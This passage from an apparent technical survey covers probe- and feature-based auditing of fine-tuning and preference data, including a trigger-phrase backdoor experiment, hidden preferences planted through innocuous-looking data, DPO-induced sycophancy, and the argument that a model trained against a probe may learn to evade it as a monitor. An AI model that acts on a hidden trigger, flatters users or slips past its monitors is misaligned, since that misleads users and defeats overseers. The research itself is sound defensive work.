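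Researchers can also look for directions without naming a concept first. In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-weight model of children's stories to produce hostile text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They then used crosscoders to find features that appeared only after this training. Crosscoders are related to sparse autoencoders but learn features across several models or layers. The method was not given the trigger, yet 96.3% of the top ten examples it identified were correct, in a dataset where half the examples contained the trigger. It requires a model that has already acquired the fault, and real faults would probably be rarer and less obvious.

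Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict unwanted behaviour before training, without a prepared direction. Their method, MDF, averages the original model's activations at the last token of each training example. It then adds a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answers test questions. If the answers change, training on the data may change them in the same way.

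The researchers tested the method on data that conveys a preference but has no visible connection to it. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item.

| Hidden preference | Before training | MDF's prediction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
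| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

MDF correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall in three of the four cases, though it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. In the fourth case, New York, it predicted a rise, but training caused a collapse. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer could not pick the best multiple without knowing the outcome. MDF needs no concept direction, but it needs test questions that reveal the behaviour, so someone must already suspect the harm. It also makes predictions only for whole datasets, so a developer who got a warning would not know which examples to remove.

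## Preference data: tracing, removing and relabelling pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, so a score for the chosen response alone can be misleading. For example, the chosen response might be a mildly insulting poem about a politician. If the rejected response is a refusal, the pair trains the model to comply with such requests. If the rejected response is a vicious poem, the pair trains the model to write milder ones. Along a harmfulness direction, the mild poem might have a projection of 2, the refusal −1 and the vicious poem 3. The chosen response then scores 2 in both pairs, but the chosen score minus the rejected score is 3 in the first pair and −1 in the second.

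The gradient of the DPO loss has the same structure. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the chosen and the rejected response in the DPO loss, which training tries to widen. Whatever the two responses' gradients have in common cancels in the bracket. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ sets the pair's weight. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the model is identical to its frozen copy, and it shrinks as the model learns to favour the chosen response.

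### Tracing a failure to individual pairs

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) scored pairs by this kind of difference to explain a real failure in OLMo 2 7B. The work is from Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect, and the 32-billion-weight version was affected even more.

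The method starts by describing the change in behaviour as a vector. Xiao and Aranguri had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that produced harmful replies only from the DPO model and only with the instruction. They then ran both models' replies through the SFT model, averaged the activations over each reply, and took the mean difference:

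$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(p_i,r_i^{\text{DPO}})-a(p_i,r_i^{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

Each training pair has a vector, $d=a(x,y_c)-a(x,y_r)$, also computed with the SFT model. This resembles projection difference, but the baseline is the rejected response instead of the model's own answer. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between $d$ and $v$, which ignores the magnitude of $d$. Xiao and Aranguri call $v$ a probe, although it is a difference of averages, not a trained classifier.

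To check that $v$ captured the failure, they added it to the SFT model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present. Steering worked best at layers 19 and 20, and they used layer 20 for the scores.

Most of the highest-scoring pairs were responses to requests for crude or explicit writing, where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. One request was for a comic trading card humiliating a real American football player. The lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite labels. In one, the chosen response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore contained contradictory labels for very similar requests.

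Developers can use this procedure only to explain a failure that has already happened, because they have to run DPO once, notice the problem and collect examples of it before scoring any data.

### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping source models

Xiao and Aranguri edited the 378,000 pairs in three ways, retraining from the SFT model each time. They tested the retrained models on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. The table shows the relative reduction in harmful responses compared with DPO on the unedited data.

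| Edit | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the source models | 84% |

They compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. One scored each pair by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings for the two responses. The other adapted LESS, the gradient method, to the DPO loss. The probe gave the largest reduction with 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, but GPT-5-mini and LESS both did better for the smallest edit. A developer who wants to inspect a short list by hand may therefore be better off with one of those.

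The probe's clearest advantage is its cost. Scoring the full dataset with it took about 12 hours on one H100 processor and cost $30, compared with 128 hours and $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 does not include the cost of building the probe.

Removing a pair eliminates its effect on the model, while swapping its labels reverses that effect, so to first order swapping changes the model twice as much. Swapping helps if the original label was a mistake, but otherwise it trains the model to prefer the worse response. The prompt in one of the five highest-scoring pairs was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would be content for a model to write.

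The side effects fit this concern. Swapping slightly lowered scores on school mathematics, and more swaps lowered them further. Removal had no noticeable effect on mathematics or following instructions. According to the main text, removal did not increase refusals of harmless requests, but the appendix shows a slight increase after both removal and swapping.

The third edit removed pairs according to which models had written the responses. Ai2, the research institute behind OLMo, had built the dataset by collecting responses from 20 language models, having GPT-4o grade them, and pairing the best response to each prompt with a random other one. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's chosen responses fell among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the largest shares. Mathematics scores did not change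 significantly.

This edit probably removed far more data, so the 84% is not directly comparable with the 63%. If the 20 models had contributed equally, it would have removed about 37% of the pairs. The choice of models was also unstable, since each ranking method picked a different four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 individual differences instead of by its match to their average.

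### Auditing the data before training

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for failures without specifying one in advance. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar difference vectors. They found a general rise in compliance with harmful requests, changes in formatting and longer greetings, but they do not claim that this method would have found the link with formatting instructions. The method still required a model that had been through DPO.

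Bhalla and colleagues removed that requirement by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to predict what a model would learn from DPO. They studied 259,842 pairs from Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3, using a Llama-3.1-8B model that had completed SFT. Single SAE features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers combined features that tend to be active together into 814 groups.

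Each pair gets a score for each feature group: the number of the group's features active only in the chosen response, minus the number active only in the rejected one, divided by the size of the group. If a group has ten features, with four active only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected one, the score is 0.3.

They then cluster the pairs by the content of their responses, ignoring which response was chosen, and compare each cluster's average score with the average elsewhere. Suppose a group of refusal features averages −0.20 in a cluster about crime fiction and 0.02 in the rest of the data. From the difference of −0.22, they would predict that DPO will make the model refuse less often in crime fiction. Subtracting the outside average corrects for general differences, such as chosen responses being longer and so activating more features of every kind. A second version of the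 audit clusters the pairs by prompt instead and identifies which response features the labels favour in each cluster.

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's responses changed. The first version explained 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2=0.9$), and the prompt-based version explained 58%. Many prompt clusters each held only about 0.1% of the data (some 260 pairs), which may be too little to alter the model much. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the figures are weaker evidence of how the model would behave on unfamiliar requests.

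The audit found several unintended lessons in the preference data. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, describes pairs in which the chosen response accepts a fictional world as a reason to help obtain an illegal substance. Other clusters encouraged links to support services, which were almost always invented, and praise for nonsensical theories of physics. One cluster contained fan fiction about characters who kill the fish in a pond by passing gas in it, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

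A developer would probably not think to write a test for the last of these in advance, which is the best argument for an audit that doesn't need a list of suspected problems. Goodfire also argues that a language model reading the data would have to guess what training will teach, but doesn't compare the two approaches directly. A language model asked to summarise clusters of pairs might also have noticed the fish.

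Ai2 (2026) says its open releases made the audit possible, since Goodfire needed the individual pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipe. Outside researchers could not do the same audit on a model whose developer publishes only the final weights.

### Filtering compared with other corrections

Once an audit has found an unwanted lesson, the developer can remove the data or change how the model learns from it. Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering with their three other methods: steering, prompting and correcting the reward. In DPO, a reward correction can take the form of an offset to the gap between the responses:

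$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\lambda\,[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]\big)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the chosen response expresses the concept more strongly, and the offset is 2. At the start of training, the pair's weight is then $\sigma(-2)=0.12$ instead of 0.5, so the model learns less from it. With an offset of −2 the weight rises to 0.88. If both responses express the concept equally, the correction does nothing.

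In the experiment that planted traits in 5% of the data, the filter removed individual tokens rather than whole pairs, because removing the planted pairs would have undone the planting. The filter was less reliable for diffuse traits. This shows that a diffuse trait is hard to cut out of a response, but leaves open whether removing whole pairs would work.

Token filtering did much better on formatting, which is easy to locate. It and reward correction most consistently returned the use of bold text, tables and emojis to the level before DPO, with little loss of general ability. However, filtering for one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Single SAE features were more specific but had a weaker effect, perhaps because the SAE had split a concept such as bold text across several features.

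Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only reward correction fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at most stop the data from weakening refusals, whereas reward correction with a larger $\lambda$ can strengthen them beyond their original level. Prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the chosen responses made the refusal direction less effective, and steering on the rejected responses worked better.

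None of the methods fully repaired the narrow behaviours. The best one for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. DPO still made the fan fiction somewhat more common after Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching preference pairs. They found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data, so the model had probably learned the behaviour earlier and DPO amplified it through related examples.

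### Sycophancy that comes from no single pair

All of these corrections need some pairs to express the unwanted behaviour more than others. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a case where this seems not to hold. (This is a separate study from the one on steering vectors and subliminal learning.) They asked OLMo 3 7B factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time, and the DPO model 32%.

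The researchers could not find this behaviour in Dolci. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. The model doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of those 11. The researchers also had a language model rate how far each response agreed with the user's stated position, and the chosen responses agreed very slightly less than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Individually, the pairs seem to discourage sycophancy.

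They propose an explanation based on who wrote the responses. In roughly half of Dolci, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The best predictor of the labels is then which model was more likely to have written a response. If $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities of a response $y$ under the large and small models, the reward that best fits the labels is $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. DPO therefore pushes the trained model towards whatever distinguishes Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gives in to the user 22.5 times as often, so the trained model may pick up this tendency along with the better answers.

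Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on the same prompts with different pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The table shows results for six of the 15 models.

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Sources' rates | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
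| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 13.6%, 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3%, 24.2% | 0.1 | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

OLMo-2-7B is by far the most sycophantic source in the table, but training on its responses made the model only slightly more sycophantic. This supports the idea that the ratio matters more than the absolute rate. The Llama row fits this idea poorly, since the trained model's rate rose from 12.5% to 21.9% even though the two sources are almost equally sycophantic. The difference in general ability between the sources may also contribute.

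The last row amounts to swapping every label. This nearly eliminated the sycophancy, but it is a poor remedy because accuracy on the full set of questions fell to 39%, compared with 58% for the original labels. The drop was partly due to long answers running into the length limit.

Removing pairs also failed to change sycophancy much when Blank and colleagues scored the data with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 pairs. They then tried logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much an instruction to yield to pressure raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. On pairs from the two Qwen models, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced at most 3 percentage points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. The same method did find sycophantic subsets in an older dataset, so the method was working.

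The amount of data helps explain these failures. With 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models, the trained model's rate was 14.3%. It rose to 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000, about the level of the official DPO model. A developer could discard more than 70% of Dolci and still get about the same rate.

How much sycophancy DPO adds depends on the test. When the user's objection named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci barely changed sycophancy on three general tests, where the SFT model already scored high. Blank and colleagues did find an increase, but with vaguer objections.

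In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with a new sycophancy direction. A judge labelled less than 1% of the data as sycophantic, including more rejected responses than chosen ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest along the new direction reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. The tokens that most activated the direction were no more related to sycophancy than those that most activated random directions.

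They also tested reward correction and prompting. Like filtering, these methods reduced sycophancy only to the extent that the model learned less from DPO overall, much as it would with a lower learning rate. The offset formula predicts this, because the correction reweights the pairs more or less arbitrarily if $s(y_c)-s(y_r)$ is unrelated to the trait.

Fel and colleagues succeeded by changing the loss to penalise the model when its preference between the two responses depended on the sycophancy direction. The penalty multiplies the activation's position along the direction by the preference's sensitivity to movement along it, then squares the product. With this penalty, the 7-billion-weight model kept nearly all the benefits of DPO, and its sycophancy stayed at the SFT model's level. The method also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion weights. Steering during training worked moderately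 well. The penalty uses the direction as a training target, and it made the original direction somewhat less effective as a monitor.

### The limits of scoring pairs one at a time

Suppose each of 125,000 pairs pushes a model towards sycophancy by 1 unit, and a score measures this push with random error that has a standard deviation of 50 units. The score is useless for ranking because the error is much larger than the push, and removing the highest-scoring fifth of the pairs removes only a fifth of the total push. But the average score over the whole dataset has a standard error of 0.14, so an average of 1 would be easy to distinguish from zero. The developer could see that the dataset encourages sycophancy without being able to identify any individual pair as responsible. Blank and colleagues do not report whether an averaged internal score would have given such a warning for Dolci.

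Other work suggests that examining a whole dataset can reveal traits that are not apparent in individual pairs. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) finds that preference labels can transmit a liking for particular animals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used logit-linear selection to choose pairs that seem unrelated to a trait. Training on these pairs with DPO increases the trait, even in models unrelated to the one that scored the data. The paper's method, SALVE, examined the selected data as a whole and recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait.

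Diffuse effects also occur in SFT data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold text, balanced arguments and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with a judge, probes, activation differences and gradients. Removing the top 10% or 25% was rarely better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such wording less often.

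Refusal was the exception, and both the judge and the probe found data that affected it. This is consistent with Xiao and Aranguri's success, since compliance and refusal are easy to tell apart within a pair. The rankings also worked on a mixture of ordinary conversations and risky financial advice that causes emergent misalignment. Removing half of the data at random left 13.9% of answers misaligned, compared with 2.7% when using the probe's ranking and none when using the judge's.

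Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the other behaviours as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning brought them out. Training only on coding problems produced them too, although some were weaker and refusal did not increase. If they are right, a filter fails because the behaviour does not come from the data being filtered, which is a different problem from every pair carrying a little of the signal. They trained on only a 1% sample of the full dataset, so filters might have more effect in larger runs.

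Some sycophancy can be seen in individual pairs, especially in data based on human preferences. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets and found more emotional validation in the preferred responses than in the others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the pressure to agree varies and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. A filter could find the cases where agreement is inappropriate if it accounts for whether the user is right.

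For the diffuse kind, choosing different source models is the most effective change to the data. Tülu 3 8B's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during its official DPO stage, which used responses that a judge had selected from many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using source models with similar levels of sycophancy, which a developer can check by testing the models before generating any pairs.

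## Disagreement between a probe and another judge

The methods described so far rank examples by a single score. A developer can also compare a probe's output with another judgment of the same example and look at the cases where the two differ. For instance, Xiao and Aranguri trusted an internal signal over the labels when they swapped the labels on suspect OLMo 2 pairs. A disagreement may reveal different things depending on where the other judgment comes from.

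| The probe disagrees with | What this may reveal | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's label | A wrong label | The probe is wrong, or the label answers a different question |
| The model's own answer | Information in the activations that the answer doesn't express | The model is biased towards one answer |
| A judge that reads the text | Harm that doesn't show in the wording | The probe responds to superficial features |
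| Another probe | An ambiguous or unfamiliar case | One of the probes is simply worse |

### Query by committee

In 1992, long before modern language models, Seung and colleagues proposed query by committee, which uses disagreement between classifiers to decide which unlabelled examples are worth paying someone to label. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) describes a simple version. The learner draws an unlabelled example, picks two classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels collected so far, and requests a label only if the two disagree.

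The reasoning is that labels for contested examples rule out the most classifiers. Suppose 16 equally plausible classifiers remain. If they split eight to eight on an example, either label will rule out eight of them. If they split 15 to one, the label will probably rule out only one. Two randomly chosen classifiers disagree about half the time on the first example and about one time in eight on the second, so the learner mostly selects contested examples. Under certain assumptions, this exponentially reduces the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy, compared with labelling random examples.

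A classifier can be uncertain about an example even when a committee of classifiers would agree on it. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan describe a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained classifier always predicts heads and is wrong 45% of the time, but seeing more flips won't improve it. A committee of such classifiers would agree on heads, so the committee method would select no more flips to label. The original version of this method assumes that every label is correct, so a single wrong one could rule out the best classifier. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan adapted it to tolerate noisy labels, and a committee of just two classifiers worked very well for tagging words by part of speech.

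### Auditing a dataset's labels

In a label audit, every example already has a label, and reviewers must decide which labels to check. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples labelled harmful or harmless, 3% of the labels are wrong, and a probe is right 95% of the time whether or not the label is correct. The probe disagrees with 285 of the 300 wrong labels and 485 of the 9,700 correct ones, so 37% of its 770 disagreements are label errors. A reviewer who checked those 770 examples would find about 12 times as many errors as one who checked 770 random examples, who would find about 23.

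An error rate of 3% is realistic for ordinary data. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% for the test sets of ten popular datasets. Safety labels can be much less reliable. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators disagreed with 27.5% of the labels they checked in WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for training safety classifiers. They disagreed more often on adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one.

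The 37% figure depends on the probe's errors being independent of the labels' errors, which they aren't if the probe was trained on the same labels. If annotators regularly marked violent fiction as harmful, the probe will learn to do the same and agree with those wrong labels. Suppose it repeats 200 of the 300 errors for this reason and otherwise behaves as before. It then disagrees with 95 wrong labels and 485 correct ones. Only 16% of the flagged labels are wrong, and the audit misses 205 errors.

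A model that trains for long enough can also memorise random errors. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026; not the group behind LARF) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They fine-tuned image classifiers on data with known label errors and counted how often the model's prediction differed from the label.

| Labels that are wrong | Disagreement after 2 passes | Disagreement after 40 passes | Flagged by gradients after 40 passes |
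|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% | 54.8% |

The disagreement rate was a good estimate of the error rate after two passes, but after 40 the model reproduced nearly all of its wrong labels, so the estimate no longer worked. A linear probe memorises less because it has far fewer weights than a full model, but it carries a similar kind of risk.

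The last column shows a method that still works after memorisation. If the model gives an example's label the probability $p_y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\ell=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ compares the score of that label with the scores of the other classes. As the model memorises the label, $1-p_y$ approaches zero and the gradient shrinks, but its pattern across the weights remains informative. Li and colleagues therefore discard the gradient's size and compare its pattern with the average for each class. They flag an example if it would fit better under the label of the closest other class.

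On average, at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong. The method mostly missed errors between classes that are easy to confuse. In one dataset, it found 28% of the errors between closely related classes and 54% of the other errors. Errors in safety data may often be between easily confused classes, such as a dangerous chemistry question labelled as homework.

Another remedy is to train the probe on part of the data and have it judge the rest, so it can't memorise the labels it checks. Confident learning, an established method for finding label errors, works this way. But splitting the data doesn't remove systematic errors. If annotators marked violent fiction as harmful throughout the dataset, a probe trained on any part of it will learn the same mistake.

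A probe and a label can also disagree when both are right. In safety preference data, the chosen response is supposed to be the safer of two, but it can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to check 92,840 pairs from two datasets. Only 11.8% had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. In one of the datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. A developer who took "chosen" to mean "safe" would find thousands of apparent errors in labels that may correctly identify the safer response.

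### When the model's answer differs from the probe

A probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones is often more accurate than the model's own answers, a gap that some researchers have described as a form of deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this gap in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Most disagreements occurred where either the probe or the model was unsure. Disagreements in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one set, where the probe also made many errors. Combining the two predictions worked better than using the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and question set, so each had some information that the other lacked.

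The gap also appears in more recent models. *Inside-Out* (2025) finds that scoring candidate answers to factual questions from a model's activations beats scoring them from its outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average advantage ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

But much of this information may be available without a probe. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's output score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no", but the gap was usually larger for valid conclusions, and this gap alone gave an AUROC of 0.887. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes"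 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores. Developers should therefore check the output probabilities before concluding that a probe has found information missing from the model's outputs.

### Training on claims that a probe accepts

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of using such a probe to choose training data. The researchers wanted models to make fewer false claims in biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They had each model write ten texts per subject and split the texts into individual claims. A probe on a middle layer classified each claim as true or false, and another language model merged the claims classified as true into a new training text. If the probe classified every claim as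 false, the training response was a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the subject.

They compared this with filtering by an external fact-checker, a model that checks each claim against Wikipedia. They also trained on Wikipedia text and on randomly chosen claims, keeping the number of claims per text the same in every case. The table shows the share of correct claims in new texts by Mistral-7B.

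| Training data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Model's own claims, random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's own claims, accepted by the fact-checker | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The probe's advantage is surprising because the probe had learned from the fact-checker's labels on other subjects, and the same fact-checker graded the final texts. By the fact-checker's standard, the training data the probe selected was also less accurate. Newman and colleagues suggest that training on true but unfamiliar claims teaches a model to assert things it hasn't learned. The gains were generally largest for subjects that seldom appear in web text, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is right, a claim that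 the fact-checker accepts and the probe rejects may be true but still bad training data for that model.

Another possible explanation is that the model partly learned to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those that only the fact-checker accepted, and the researchers controlled the number of claims but not how specific they were.

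Fine-tuning removed most of the false claims from Mistral's biographies, but also more than half of the true ones. Before fine-tuning, the biographies contained about 63 claims each, of which roughly 19 were correct. Afterwards they contained between ten and eleven, of which about eight were correct, and the model declined to answer 29% of the time instead of 1%.

### Harm that a text judge misses

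For safety data, disagreement would be most valuable when a probe flags harmful examples that a text judge misses, such as ones that look harmless but weaken refusals. But when only the probe flags an example, it may be wrong. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests learned superficial patterns and did poorly on unfamiliar data, while the same models classified the requests accurately when prompted directly.

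The training data encourages such shortcuts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, point out that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone. They built harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label. In one pair, one text asks for a printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the other asks about stage money. A developer could test a probe on such pairs before trusting it over a text judge.

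Some disagreements only reflect different standards. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language-model judge labelled 1,050 prompts and responses, and all three agreed on 948. One person labelled 103 as harmful, the other 161, and the judge 163. A probe trained on the first person's labels would disagree with the judge fairly often, but those disagreements would not be evidence of hidden harm.

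Retraining could show whether the probe or the judge is better at identifying harmful examples when they disagree. A developer could train three models, one without examples that only the probe flags, one without the same number that only the judge flags, and one without the same number chosen at random. If the first model were the safest, the probe would have found harm that the judge missed. No published study appears to have done this.

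### Disagreement between two probes

No published study appears to have selected safety training data by the disagreement between two probes. The closest work is *D²-Monitor* (2026), which monitors diffusion language models. These models write by revising a whole text over several steps, and *D²-Monitor* applies a probe at every step. When the score came close to the decision boundary at any step, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) was 10 to 14 points lower. This suggests that an unstable verdict identifies hard cases, but the study compared one probe's scores at different steps, and it monitored outputs rather than selecting training data.

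Two probes need to differ enough to disagree usefully. A common way to form a committee of neural networks is to start training each one from different random weights. This doesn't work for standard regularised linear probes, because training has a single best solution and the probes would all converge to it. The developer has to train them on different examples or different layers instead. If the probes confidently contradict each other, the example is probably unlike their training data, and labelling more examples of its kind should help. If both give a probability near 0.5, the case may be ambiguous, and the developer may need a clearer policy instead of more labels.

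### Review or automatic deletion

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two judges who disagree cannot both be entirely correct. The disagreement does not show which is wrong, so an automatic rule has to assume an answer. The table compares four ways of handling the 770 disagreements in the first audit example, assuming that a human reviewer is also right 95% of the time and makes independent errors.

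| Action | Examples left | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 300 |
| Replace the labels with the probe's verdicts | 10,000 | 500 |
| Delete the examples | 9,230 | 15 |
| Have a person review them | 10,000 | about 54 |

Automatic relabelling makes the dataset worse, because the probe is wrong more often than the labels. Deletion leaves the fewest errors, but it removes the 485 correctly labelled examples that the probe gets wrong. If the probe reacts to the word "kill", the deleted examples will include harmless questions about how to kill time, which could teach a model not to refuse such requests. The reasoning behind query by committee suggests that contested examples are the most informative once they have a reliable label.

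Deleting flagged examples can still work when the flags are precise and there is plenty of data. When Li and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the flagged examples, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on average, while removing random examples did not help. Their flags were about 94% precise, compared with 37% in the audit example.

Review takes more work, but a probe can narrow what people have to read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a first stage that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases on for closer analysis, and lie detectors can do the same for a model's answers. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the probe and the label agree, since disagreement can't reveal errors they share. In the example where the probe had learned 200 of the annotators' mistakes, about 2% of the agreements were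 wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain around 11 errors.

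## The argument that selection spoils the monitor

A probe that can choose training data could often also monitor the trained model. Some AI safety researchers argue that developers have to pick one of these uses, because a signal that has helped to train a model can no longer reveal what is wrong with it. The argument has four premises:

1. Using a signal in training creates pressure to score well on it.
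2. A model can respond to that pressure by escaping the signal instead of behaving better.
3. A model that has escaped the signal during training will also escape it when the developer uses it as a monitor.
4. The loss in monitoring outweighs the gain in behaviour.

People usually make this argument about rewards and loss terms, which act on the model throughout training. It applies less obviously to a filter that runs once before training starts.

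### Filtering a fixed pool once

Suppose a pool has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are bad. A probe catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and the developer removes everything it flags. This removes 900 bad examples and 450 good ones. Of the 8,650 that remain, 100 are bad, so the bad share falls from 10% to about 1.2%. But the probe missed all 100 of those, so running it again on the remaining data would flag nothing.

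The effect on monitoring depends on why the probe missed them. Suppose a model trained on the whole pool gives 100 bad replies in 10,000, and it learns each kind of misbehaviour in proportion to the number of examples. The table shows how many bad replies the same probe would catch as a monitor.

| Training data | Bad replies | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Filtered, when the probe misses one particular kind | 10 | 0 | 10 |
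| Filtered, when the probe's misses are random | 10 | 9 | 1 |

If the probe consistently misses one kind of misbehaviour, such as fraud in polite business language, the model learns only misbehaviour that the probe can't detect. If the misses are random, the 100 remaining examples are a representative sample of the original 1,000, and the probe works as well as before.

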